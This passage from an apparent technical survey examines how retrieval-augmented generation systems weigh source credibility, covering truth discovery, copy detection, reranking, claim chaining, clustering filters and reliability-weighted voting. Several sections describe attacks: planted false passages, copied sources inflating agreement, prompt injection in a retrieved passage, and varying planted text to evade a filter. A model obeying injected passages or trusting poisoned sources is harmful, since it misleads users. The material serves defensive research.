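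On simulated sources, the estimates are close to the true values. In one example, the six true values are 0.84, 0.26, 0.86, 0.99, 0.29 and 0.94, and the estimates are 0.80, 0.26, 0.89, 0.98, 0.32 and 0.93. Most of the time is spent answering the checking questions, which takes just under a minute per source on a single graphics processor, or 14.8 hours for 1,000 sources. The loop takes less than 0.2 seconds. The estimates stay fixed between updates, so a hacked account would keep its high weight until the next one.

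### Copied claims

Now suppose that two websites copy all of C's answers, making five sources. In the first round, C and its copies outvote A and B on question 1 by three to two and outvote A on question 4 by three to one. The winning answers are y, x, x and y, the same as C's. C and its copies get a reliability of 1.0, while A falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and B from 2/3 to 1/3. With N = 5, the weights are 4 for C and for each copy, 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B, and further rounds do not change the result. The copies have reversed the ranking without adding any new information.

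Basic truth discovery assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Hwang and colleagues' simulated sources satisfy this assumption exactly, because each mistake is a random choice among nine wrong answers. This helps explain why their estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones even when seven of nine sources were wrong 90% of the time. With 60% coverage, the right answer to a question gets 1.5 votes on average, and each wrong answer gets about 0.4. If the seven bad sources had all taken their false answers from the same website, the shared wrong answer would have got 3.8 votes on average.

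Websites often copy from each other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines, both of which spread across many sources. News sites also print the same agency reports, so ten matching articles may all come from one reporter. Anyone who plants several agreeing pages exploits the same weakness in using agreement to estimate reliability.

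*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposed a way to detect copying between sources. Li and colleagues explain that the main clue is shared mistakes, because two accurate sources will agree on true claims anyway. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2 / 10). If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they do so on about 16%. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

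Copying is hard to detect because the system has to know which answers are mistakes. C and its copies agree on all four questions. If the system knew that their answers to questions 1 and 4 were wrong, the evidence would favor copying by more than 2,000 to 1. But the loop has marked those answers correct, so the evidence favors copying by only about 2 to 1. The 2009 method therefore estimates copying and truth together. Each round of voting gives less weight to suspected copies, and the winning answers are then used to update the estimates of which sources are copies.

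Looking for shared mistakes doesn't catch a site that copies from a good source, since there are few mistakes to share. Such copying does little harm until the good source makes an error, and then each copy counts as another vote for it. Li and colleagues describe other methods that help in some settings. A system can look at which source changes its claims first, use records of who follows and reposts whom on a social network, or group sources that behave alike and combine their information group by group. But comparing every pair of sources is impractical on the whole web, so Dong and colleagues left copy detection out of *Knowledge-Based Trust*. RA-RAG doesn't check for copying either.

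### A test on real claims

Hwang and colleagues also tested their estimates on two politicians and the breaking-news account on X. They used verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, for the politicians, and checked the account's posts by hand against fact-checking sites. They turned each claim into a question of the form "Is it true that ...?", retrieved the top 20 results from Google News and had GPT-4o-mini answer. The last column gives the share of individual claims that the system judged correctly.

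| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Fact-checked reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates are within 0.08 of the fact-checked values and put the three sources in the right order. They look more accurate than the individual judgments because opposite errors partly cancel. For the X account, the figures imply that the system rejected roughly 35 true posts and accepted roughly 15 false ones. These 50 or so errors shift the estimate by only about 20 posts. A system that used these judgments to decide which posts to believe would have accepted about a quarter of the false ones.

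A test on three sources is enough to show that the procedure can work on real claims, but not how often it does. A random ordering of three sources would be correct one time in six. The test also had unusually good evidence, because reporters write a great deal about what prominent politicians claim. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to have difficulty with specialized topics, where fewer sources can confirm or contradict a claim. They describe no step that excludes fact-checkers' own articles from the Google News results, so the model may sometimes have read the verdict it was supposed to reach independently.

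The test also provides little evidence about whether the loop can weigh sources against each other. The checking questions all came from the three sources under test, so the reliability estimates for the news sites that supplied the evidence were less precise. The test mainly shows that GPT-4o-mini can check well-covered claims against news reports.

To cover more levels of reliability, Hwang and colleagues drew samples from the same claims, varying the share of true claims from 10% to 90%. For the X account, the correlation between estimated and true reliability was 0.99. But a judge with constant error rates would get a correlation of 1 even if its estimates were far off, because they would still rise linearly with true reliability. For example, a judge that accepted 80% of true posts and 25% of false ones would estimate a reliability of 0.31 for a sample with 10% true posts and 0.75 for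 one with 90%.

### Scoring passages by their similarity in *CrEst*

RA-RAG requires a known publisher for each passage and many answers from each publisher. *CrEst* (2025) requires neither, because it scores the passages retrieved for a single question by how close they are to one another. It can therefore score a page from an unknown website. The approach comes from weak supervision, which combines many unreliable labels into better ones by estimating each labeler's accuracy from how often the labelers agree. *CrEst* treats each passage as a labeler.

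The method turns every passage into an embedding and assumes that there is an unseen "true" document with an embedding of its own. A passage's credibility score is high if its embedding is close to the true one. With eᵢ as the expected squared distance between passage i and the true document, the score is

sᵢ = 1 / eᵢ

Nobody can measure eᵢ directly, but the distances between passages are measurable. The model assumes that the squared distance δᵢⱼ between two passages is, on average, the sum of their distances from the truth, eᵢ + eⱼ. Three passages give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them gives

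eᵢ = ½ (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

The formula in the paper's main text lacks the brackets, but the derivation in the appendix requires them. Suppose the squared distance is 0.4 between the agency page on ibuprofen and the news story, 1.0 between the agency page and the forum post, and 1.2 between the news story and the forum post. The estimated distances from the truth are 0.1 for the agency page, 0.3 for the news story and 0.9 for the forum post. Their scores are 10, 3.3 and 1.1.

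Adding the distances is valid only if the passages' errors are independent. If two passages err in the same direction, they are closer to each other than the sum of their distances from the truth, and the formula underestimates both errors. For two identical passages, δᵢⱼ is 0 and the other two distances are equal, so eᵢ is 0 and the score is infinite before any rescaling. Copies are therefore at least as damaging here as in RA-RAG's loop. The formula can also give a negative distance for a passage that lies between two others.

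Close embeddings are also weak evidence that two passages agree, because embeddings reflect a passage's topic more than its claims. The method repeats the calculation with several embedding models to reduce random error, but all of them probably share this fault.

*CrEst* describes two ways to use the scores:

- The prompt variant writes "low", "medium" or "high" credibility beside each passage. It does this once for each embedding model's set of scores, so the language model answers the question several times. The system embeds the answers, applies the same distance calculation to them and picks the most central one.
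- The attention variant rescales each set of scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them. It then multiplies the attention that the language model pays to each passage by that passage's average score, and adjusts the result so that the total stays the same. The language model then answers only once.

The experiments used three open models and five sets of questions. The table shows the share of responses that contain the correct answer for two of these sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the latter made up of real Google searches. InstructRAG, a competing method, has the model reason about the relevance of each passage before answering.

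| Questions and model | Ordinary RAG | InstructRAG | Prompt variant | Attention variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 43.0% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| HotpotQA, Mistral Nemo | 45.6% | 64.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| HotpotQA, Gemma 7B | 26.6% | 25.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 57.9% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral Nemo | 55.8% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 60.9% |
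| Natural Questions, Gemma 7B | 42.7% | 59.1% | 73.8% | 45.6% |

Each variant gave more correct answers than ordinary RAG in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The prompt variant beat InstructRAG in ten of them, but with Mistral Nemo it lost on four of the five question sets. Combining the attention variant with InstructRAG worked better than either alone for Mistral 7B, with 70.7% on HotpotQA, but for Gemma it often did worse than ordinary RAG. The abstract of *CrEst* reports an accuracy gain of up to 26.86%. This is almost exactly the difference between this combination and ordinary RAG for Mistral Nemo on HotpotQA, and it matches no result for the method by itself.

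It is hard to tell how much of the prompt variant's gain comes from the credibility scores. Asking a model several times and choosing the most typical answer can improve accuracy without any scores, and the experiments don't include a control that uses the same number of prompts with random labels. The attention variant avoids this problem because it answers only once, and its gains are mostly smaller.

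The main experiments also use ordinary search results, where the usual problem is irrelevance. An off-topic passage is far from the others in embedding space, so the method can detect it easily. On Natural Questions, passages that contained the answer tended to score higher than those that didn't, but this doesn't show that the method can detect false statements.

One experiment does test falsehoods. It takes passages for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and replaces the correct answer in 20% to 80% of them with another word of the same kind. The prompt variant held up somewhat better than InstructRAG with the two Mistral models and much better with Gemma. But the altered passages differ from the originals by only a word or so, and as their share grew, the distances within each group became more alike, so the scores separated the two groups less well. *CrEst* acknowledges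 that false passages can receive high scores once they make up more than half of the results, but argues that this is rare in practice.

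## Reranking and filtering passages by credibility

The simplest way to use credibility scores is to apply them before the passages reach the language model. The retriever searches as usual, and an extra step then reorders the passages or removes some of them. The model receives an ordinary prompt without the scores.

### Weighting similarity by source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon rank passages with the formula

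score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

where λ(s) is the weight for source type s. They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Blogs get 0.50. In an invented example, a blog post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. It falls below a peer-reviewed study with a similarity of only 0.60, which scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Sources of unknown type get 0.35, less than the 0.40 for user-generated text, so an unrated local newspaper would rank below an equally similar forum post.

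The system retrieves three times as many passages as it needs, then reranks them. If the model received five passages and the system retrieved only those five, reranking could change their order but not which ones reached the model. Retrieving 15 lets the credibility weights affect the selection, but a trustworthy passage ranked 16th by similarity is still excluded.

In the test on 120 health documents, reranking raised Precision@5, the share of the top five documents that are relevant, from 0.48 to 0.72. Across the ten questions, the number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 24 to 36 out of 50, while the number of misleading documents fell only from 16 to 14. The number of misleading documents fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two.

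The gain in precision is hard to interpret because documents count as "relevant" if they are on topic, whether or not they are true. All five reranked documents counted as relevant for at least one question, yet every question had at least one misleading document in its top five. Either misleading documents can count as relevant or the two figures come from different runs. The gain in topical relevance is also surprising because the weights are based only on the source. The most likely reason is that most of the on-topic documents in this collection came from trusted types of source, which may not be true of other collections.

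The conditions favored the method. All ten misleading documents were correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated, so the system could identify the weak sources from metadata alone. A government page could outrank a misleading document even if it was less than half as similar to the query. Many of the misleading documents still kept their places, which suggests that the collection had few other documents on the same topics to replace them. A larger collection might give better results, but the penalty would disappear if the source labels were false.

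The weights also have to differ a lot to have much effect. On four of the questions, similarity alone gave a precision of 0.50. Weights with a range of 0.25 raised it only to 0.55, while the standard weights, with a range of 0.65, raised it to 0.80. Widening the range further did not improve precision.

An optional step increases a document's weight by the sum of its three nearest neighbors' weights, each multiplied by the neighbor's similarity to the document and by 0.1. This had little effect in the test, but it could boost unreliable documents that resemble trusted ones. For example, if an AI-generated post closely imitates three peer-reviewed studies, with a similarity of 0.8 to each, its weight rises from 0.30 to 0.53.

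### Multiplying and adding

When a system multiplies each passage's similarity score by a source weight, the ratio between two weights determines how much extra similarity the less trusted passage needs to rank higher. Passages in a candidate pool often have close similarity scores, such as the 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77 in the ibuprofen example, while the source weights differ by a factor of up to three, so the type of source largely decides the order.

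A strong credibility weight can promote a trusted page that doesn't answer the question. Suppose a health agency's page on giving ibuprofen to children with a fever has a similarity of 0.60, and a pharmacist's blog post that answers the question exactly has 0.90. After weighting, the agency page scores 0.54 and the blog post 0.45. If the agency has several such pages, they can fill the prompt with accurate text that doesn't help the model answer.

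Jiang and colleagues add the two values instead, and apply the sum to single claims:

reliability = 0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

When a system ranks passages by a weighted sum of relevance and credibility, high credibility can make up for almost no relevance. For example, an agency page about tax returns, with a similarity of 0.10 to the ibuprofen question and a credibility of 0.90, scores 0.58. That puts it just ahead of the forum post, which scores 0.57 (similarity 0.82, credibility 0.40). Multiplying the two values instead gives the tax page 0.09 and the forum post 0.33, so the tax page drops out. A system that adds them needs another safeguard against irrelevant passages, such as a small candidate pool.

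The two values also need the same scale. Jiang and colleagues rate credibility from 0 to 10, and their printed formula shows no conversion. Without one, a single rating point would outweigh the whole range of similarity from 0 to 1. They chose the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 by testing different values with ideal scores. Estimated scores contain more errors, so the best weight for credibility in practice is probably lower.

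### Removing passages

Exclusion keeps low-credibility passages away from the model completely, but the model can't recover a sound passage that the system removes by mistake. Suppose the scoring method wrongly puts one sound passage in five below the threshold, and its errors are independent. If only one passage contains the answer, the system loses it for 20% of questions. If three passages contain it, the system loses all three less than 1% of the time. But if a question needs facts from four different passages, all four survive only 41% of the time. Exclusion therefore loses few answers when the sources repeat one another, but many when each source contributes something different.

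Several groups, including Deng and colleagues in their attention experiments, have used exclusion as a baseline. Hwang and colleagues narrow down the sources before taking a vote. Jiang and colleagues tested a version that writes credibility scores in the prompt and also removes passages below a threshold. Across three models and three datasets, it got the same EM as the scores alone in six of nine cases and differed by at most 0.2 points in the rest. The threshold probably removed hardly any passages, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of exclusion.

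Pan and colleagues argue for labeling low-credibility passages rather than removing them, because credibility estimates are imprecise and removal can lose useful information. They compared their own 7-billion-parameter model, which received every passage with a credibility label, with ordinary models that received only the passages left after the low-credibility ones were removed. They conclude from results on six datasets that keeping the passages is better.

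However, their own model had also been trained to use the labels, and training makes a large difference. On EvolvingTempQA, one of their datasets, which has 321 questions about the news and includes irrelevant and outdated articles among the passages, ChatGPT answered 67.3% correctly when given labeled passages, and the trained model answered 82.6%. A trained model using labels could therefore beat an ordinary model that discards passages, even if discarding works better than labeling for the ordinary model. A fair test would give the same model labeled passages in one run and filtered passages in another.

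Ordinary models may make poor use of labels. Pan and colleagues also tried putting the more relevant passages first, without labels. For six models without the special training, this worked better than labels in 29 of 42 comparisons. Because they ordered the passages by relevance, the result doesn't show that reranking by credibility would work equally well.

### Curated collections

A curated collection takes exclusion to its limit. Editors decide in advance what the retriever can find, and the system never searches anything else.

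Einarsson and colleagues compared open web search with a collection of about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013 for an Icelandic website about the European Union. A Gemini model answered each of 287 questions twice, once from the articles and once from the web. Reviewers judged that the answer addressed the question in 48.5% of their evaluations of article-based answers and 91.5% of their evaluations of web-based answers. They reviewed both answers for 179 questions. Only the web-based answer addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and only the article-based answer did in eight.

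Most of the failures were harmless, because in 87% of them the model wrote that the site's material didn't contain enough information. When the collection covered a question, the reviewers considered 87% of the answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers that addressed the question. Factual accuracy was similar, at 89% and 85%. However, these figures compare different sets of questions, and the collection's set contains only those it covered.

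The study can't show how much more trustworthy the collection was than web search. Reviewers flagged a source in 6% of the collection's answers and 35% of the web search answers, but they could flag the site's own articles only as outdated and couldn't flag web pages for that reason. The collection's reputation rests on the editors' original checks, and nobody had updated its articles since 2013. Many of the questions were about a 2026 referendum, so some of the gap in coverage came from the collection's age rather than its small size.

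A list of approved websites is a compromise between the two. Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions with and without the list in their web-search prompt, and the list raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%. Unlisted sites aren't necessarily unreliable, but asking the model to prefer certain sites clearly doesn't restrict it to them. A filter in the search tool would, but Einarsson and colleagues warn that it would give considerable editorial power to whoever maintains the list, which is awkward for a public body.

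A filter also can't add a good source that the search missed. In the original 287 web answers, the model never cited Iceland's public broadcaster, the country's most widely used news source. In the later runs, it cited the broadcaster 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The model and questions were the same, but the citation format had changed and a few days had passed.

### Ranking claims and linking them in ReliableRAG

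Removing a whole passage because of one false claim also removes its correct claims. This loss is greatest for questions that need several facts. Jiang and colleagues designed ReliableRAG for these questions. It selects individual claims and links them into chains.

1. A language model extracts the claims in each document as triples.
2. Another model, GLM-4-Flash, rates each triple using its own knowledge. It considers whether the subject and object exist and then whether the stated relation between them is true. The system can do these first two steps in advance.
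3. When a question arrives, the system calculates each triple's reliability with the weighted sum and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
4. A language model sees these triples as a multiple-choice list. Option A means that the evidence already suffices, and each other option adds one triple to the chain.
5. The system follows several of the most probable options at once. It multiplies the probabilities of the choices along each chain, keeps the chains with the highest products and drops the rest. This procedure is called beam search.
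6. It adds each chain to the question, recalculates the similarities and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the chains end or reach a maximum length.

One test question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use as a mascot under Leo Harris's handshake deal with Walt Disney. The system first selects a triple stating that the deal concerned Donald Duck. It then adds this triple to the question and finds a second one, which gives 1934 as the year Donald Duck was created. If the model gave these choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the chain's confidence would be 0.72. In a planted document, the deal is about Mickey Mouse, but the triples from that document don't reach the final chains.

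Beam search keeps alternatives open, so the system can recover from a poor first choice. Accuracy stopped improving when Jiang and colleagues allowed chains of more than four triples.

The two variants of the method differ in what they put in the prompt. TBS writes out the triples as short text, which takes about 156 tokens (words or parts of words) on HotpotQA, compared with 580 for ordinary RAG. SBS includes the full text of the documents that supplied the triples, starting with the document that supplied the most.

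The table shows exact-match scores for Llama3-8B with one false document per question. 2WikiMultiHopQA is another set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. "No scoring" means Jiang and colleagues removed the step that ranks triples by reliability.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| TBS, no scoring | 37.8% | 30.1% | 17.2% |
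| TBS, estimated scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| TBS, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| SBS, no scoring | 24.1% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| SBS, estimated scores | 32.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| SBS, ideal scores | 55.1% | 43.7% | 30.9% |

Estimated credibility scores improved TBS by at most 2.5 points over no scoring, and made it slightly worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of its advantage over ordinary RAG therefore comes from extracting and linking triples, not from judging their credibility. The scores matter more for SBS, where they add 8 to 9 points, because a badly chosen triple there brings a whole false document into the prompt.

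When the credibility scores are estimated, TBS still had the highest EM in eight of nine combinations of three models and three datasets, beating the best competing method by 1.2 to 7.5 points. In the ninth, it trailed TruthfulRAG by 0.1 points. TruthfulRAG looks for conflicting facts in a knowledge graph and uses no credibility scores.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the weighted sum to whole documents instead of triples. With ideal credibility scores, this gave 47.9% on HotpotQA, 24.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.3% on MuSiQue. Ordinary RAG reaches 49.9%, 23.5% and 18.9% when there are no false documents. Ranking documents with perfect scores roughly undoes the harm of the false ones, which is about the most it can be expected to do. The full system scores higher, which shows that it also helps the model combine facts from several documents.

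Estimated scores fall short partly because single claims are hard to judge. GLM-4-Flash scored a sound document above a false one about 86% of the time, but the figure for triples was 67%. The triple figure somewhat understates the model's ability, since the test counted every triple from a false document as false, including true ones. A stronger rating model helps. Replacing GLM-4-Flash with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in a simplified version of TBS without chains raised EM on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

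A more basic limit is that the rating model relies on what it learned in training, so it has little basis for rating claims about last week's news or a company's internal rules. Answering questions about such topics is one of the main reasons for using RAG. Preparing triples in advance is also impractical for open web search, because the retrieved pages can't be predicted.

### Filtering without source ratings in TrustRAG

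*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that needs no ratings of sources or passages. It targets false passages that an attacker plants to make the model give a particular wrong answer. These passages often resemble one another, because the attacker generates them all with the same model and adjusts them to match the same question.

The system divides the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters with K-means, a standard method that groups nearby points. It treats an unusually tight cluster as suspicious. Before removing the cluster, it measures how much wording the passages share, since the cluster may contain a single false passage among sound ones. If the overlap is low, it keeps the passages.

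*CrEst* treats similarity between passages as evidence of credibility, whereas TrustRAG would probably delete five nearly identical passages. If five newspapers print the same agency report, TrustRAG may therefore misclassify the copies as an attack.

The filter detects groups of near-copies, so it can do little against a single planted passage. A second stage therefore has the model write down relevant information from its training. The model compares this information with the remaining passages, sets aside conflicting or irrelevant material, and chooses whether to answer from memory or from the passages.

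Zhou and colleagues tested the stages with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions as the number of planted passages increases.

| Method | None | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71% | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 58% | 51% | 27% |
| TrustRAG, filter only | 65% | 43% | 62% | 67% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 82% | 82% | 83% | 83% |

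The filter alone worked better against two or five false passages than against one. With one, the attacker got the intended wrong answer for 50% of questions, compared with 2% with two. Without an attack, the filter lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, presumably because it removed some useful passages. On the other two datasets, accuracy changed by at most two points in either direction. The results appear to be based on 100 questions per dataset, so small differences mean little.

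The second stage provides most of the protection against a single false passage, and it depends on what the model remembers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of these questions correctly without any passages. On HotpotQA it answered 38% correctly from memory but 66% with both stages and one planted passage, so it does more than answer from memory. Its memory would still help little with events after its training, and could even lead it to reject a correct new report that contradicts what it learned.

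An attacker might also vary the false passages to avoid forming a tight group. Zhou and colleagues tested this by changing the passages' style, meaning and line of argument. With Mistral Nemo and both stages in use, accuracy on Natural Questions stayed between 64% and 68%, compared with 69% without an attack. They report this result only for the full system, so it doesn't show whether the filter still caught the varied passages or the model's memory compensated for the ones it missed. The full system makes three model calls per question and takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

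## Answering from each source separately and voting by reliability

After reranking and filtering, the model still reads the remaining passages together. A false passage can change how the model treats the others, for example by claiming that the health agency has withdrawn its warning. It can also contain a command to ignore everything else in the prompt, an attack called prompt injection. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, planted one such passage among ten. With Llama 2 as the model, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer to 97% of their questions about recent news.

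The alternative is to have the model answer several times, each time from a single source or passage. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it. The system must combine these answers, for example by a vote in which reliable sources count for more.

### The answering step in RA-RAG

Hwang and colleagues' system, RA-RAG, estimates reliabilities in advance from agreement between sources. When a question arrives, it uses them as follows.

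1. It starts with the most reliable source and retrieves the three passages from that source that best match the question.
2. As in the estimation loop, the model answers from these passages alone or writes "I don't know", and the filter turns unsupported answers into "I don't know".
3. The system moves on to the next most reliable source and stops when κ sources have given an answer. Hwang and colleagues set κ to 4.
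4. It groups two answers together if a small language model judges that each follows from the other.
5. It adds up the weights of the sources behind each group and returns an answer from the group with the largest total.

The filter rejects an answer if its support from the passages scores below 0.1. It can't catch a false answer taken from a false passage, because the passage does support it. When Hwang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B false passages for TriviaQA questions, the filter reduced the share of wrong answers only from 76% to 71%. It also discards some correct answers. With sound passages for HotpotQA questions, the share of correct answers fell from 83% to 76%, and a stricter threshold of 0.8 would have reduced it to 59%.

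Step 3 selects sources that are both reliable and relevant. With 1,000 simulated sources, the full method had an accuracy of 76.8% on Natural Questions, compared with 68.9% for taking the four most reliable sources without checking whether they had anything on the topic.

### When does season 8 of *Shameless* come back?

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the vote with a question about a television series, whose correct answer is November 2017. There are six sources, so each source's weight is 6 times its estimated reliability, minus 1.

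| Source | Estimated reliability | Answer | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | I don't know | – |
| 2 | 0.26 | November 2018 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | November 2017 | 4.34 |
| 4 | 0.98 | I don't know | – |
| 5 | 0.32 | 11/2018 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.93 | I don't know | – |

A plain vote picks 2018 by two to one, while the weighted vote picks 2017 by 4.34 to 1.48. Three of the four most reliable sources gave no answer, so getting the right answer depended on a single source and a good estimate of its reliability. Without the grouping step, "November 2018" and "11/2018" would count as different answers, and the plain vote would be a three-way tie.

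### The best weight for a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, x and y, which are equally likely before anyone has answered. Source i is right with probability pᵢ, and the sources make their mistakes independently. If x is true, the probability of the answers received is the product of pᵢ for every source that said x and 1 − pᵢ for every source that said y. If y is true, the two factors change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds in favor of x:

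odds = ∏ᵢ said x pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) × ∏ᵢ said y (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ

The system makes the fewest errors if it picks x whenever these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the condition becomes

Σᵢ said x wᵢ > Σᵢ said y wᵢ,  with wᵢ = ln( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) )

This is a weighted vote in which each source's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). If all sources are equally reliable and better than chance, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses this to justify plain majority voting among repeated answers from one language model.

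A simpler choice is a weight that is linear in reliability, such as 4(p − ½), which closely approximates the log-odds near p = ½. For two possible answers, Li and Yu's simplified weight, Lw − 1, is half of this, and halving every weight doesn't change the result of the vote. RA-RAG's weight is also linear but is zero at a different reliability.

| Reliability p | Log-odds | 4(p − ½) | RA-RAG, six sources |
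|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 4.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 | 4.94 |

The two middle columns differ most for very good sources. Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.99 disagrees with two sources at 0.80. The log-odds weights favor the first source by 4.60 to 2.77, and it is about six times as likely to be right as the other two. The linear weights favor the other two by 2.40 to 1.96. Berend and Kontorovich point out that a linear rule can't take full advantage of a single excellent source.

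The linear weight is safer when the reliabilities are rough estimates. A source that has answered five checking questions correctly has an estimated reliability of 1, so its log-odds are infinite and no number of other sources can outvote it, while its linear weight is only 2. Berend and Kontorovich show that when the true reliabilities are unknown, no rule is best for every possible set of them. They analyze the linear weight for sources with short records and the log-odds for sources with long ones. A common compromise is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, which gives the source with five correct answers a log-odds weight of ln 6, or 1.8. Li and Yu also argue for the linear weight because it minimizes an upper limit they derive for the error rate of a weighted vote.

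### Sources that are usually wrong

A source that is right less often than chance has negative log-odds, so its vote should count against its own answer. If a source that is right 20% of the time answers "yes" to a yes/no question, "no" is four times as likely as "yes". Suppose the two weakest sources in the *Shameless* example, with reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, both answer "yes" to such a question and the others abstain. The evidence favors "no" by six to one. RA-RAG would return "yes" with a total weight of 1.48, because its weights are still positive at these reliabilities and because it chooses only among answers that some source gave.

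In the simulation, however, each question has nine wrong answers, so a source with a reliability of 0.26 is well above chance. The general log-odds formula from Li and Yu gives the two sources that said 2018 a total of 2.59 and the source that said 2017 a weight of 4.29, so 2017 wins, as it does with RA-RAG's weights. If that source had a reliability of only 0.50, RA-RAG would still pick 2017, by 2.00 to 1.48, but the log-odds formula would pick 2018, by 2.59 to 2.20. The formula takes into account that two independent sources seldom give the same wrong answer when there are nine possible ones.

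Negative weights are risky outside simulations because a source may not go on being wrong as often as before. A dishonest publisher with a negative weight could also make the system reject a true claim by publishing it.

### Accuracy and cost

Hwang and colleagues compared RA-RAG with other methods on nine simulated sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each source had relevant passages for 60% of the questions. RobustRAG, from Xiang and colleagues, also answers from each passage separately but weights every passage equally. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B, which answered 25.3% of the questions correctly without passages.

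| Method | One bad source | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.6% | 54.0% | 36.8% | 20.1% |
| Plain vote between sources | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Vote weighted by true reliabilities | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

When most sources are good, nearly all of the improvement comes from answering from each source separately. With three bad sources, an unweighted vote beats ordinary RAG by 18 points, and weighting the votes by reliability adds 3 more. With seven bad sources, the unweighted vote gains 3 points and the weights add 23. Some of the unweighted vote's advantage may come from reading more text, since it can use up to 27 passages and ordinary RAG used ten.

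Even weighting votes by the sources' true reliabilities can't make up for missing evidence. With seven bad sources and two good ones, neither good source has a relevant passage for about 16% of the questions. RA-RAG doesn't require a minimum weight, so for these questions it returns an answer from a bad source instead of abstaining.

Hwang and colleagues found that RA-RAG didn't always outperform Self-RAG, a version of Llama 2 trained to judge whether retrieved passages are relevant and support its answers. On TriviaQA with one bad source, Self-RAG answered 94.1% of questions correctly, while RA-RAG, using ordinary Llama 2, answered 90.3%. With seven bad sources, RA-RAG answered 70.1% correctly and Self-RAG 53.8%.

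Answering from each source separately takes more work. The next table shows the average cost per question on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, with and without selecting four sources.

| Number of sources | Tokens, all sources | Tokens, with selection | Accuracy, all sources | Accuracy, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,138 | 3,055 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 6,272 | 4,251 | 74.4% | 72.7% |
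| 1,000 | 627,115 | 5,415 | 78.0% | 76.8% |

With 1,000 sources, selection cuts the number of model calls from 1,000 to about nine and the price from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent, but lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. In a separate timing test, an answer took 1.8 seconds with 1,000 sources, compared with 0.3 seconds for ordinary RAG. The system must also search each source's documents separately, which is easier in a fixed database than on the open web.

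### Votes without reliability scores

RobustRAG needs no information about sources, and for some questions it can prove that an attack would fail. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question is answered from ten passages, and an attacker can plant one of them. The planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one, and the answers from the other nine stay the same. If those nine split five to three to one, the leading answer is safe, because one more vote gives the second answer only four. If they split five to four, the attacker can force a tie. In general, the leading answer is safe if it leads by more votes than the number of passages the attacker can plant.

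This proof holds whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. On 100 multiple-choice questions about recent news, RobustRAG with Llama 2 answered 78% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 69%. Ordinary RAG answered 79% correctly without an attack but has no such guarantee.

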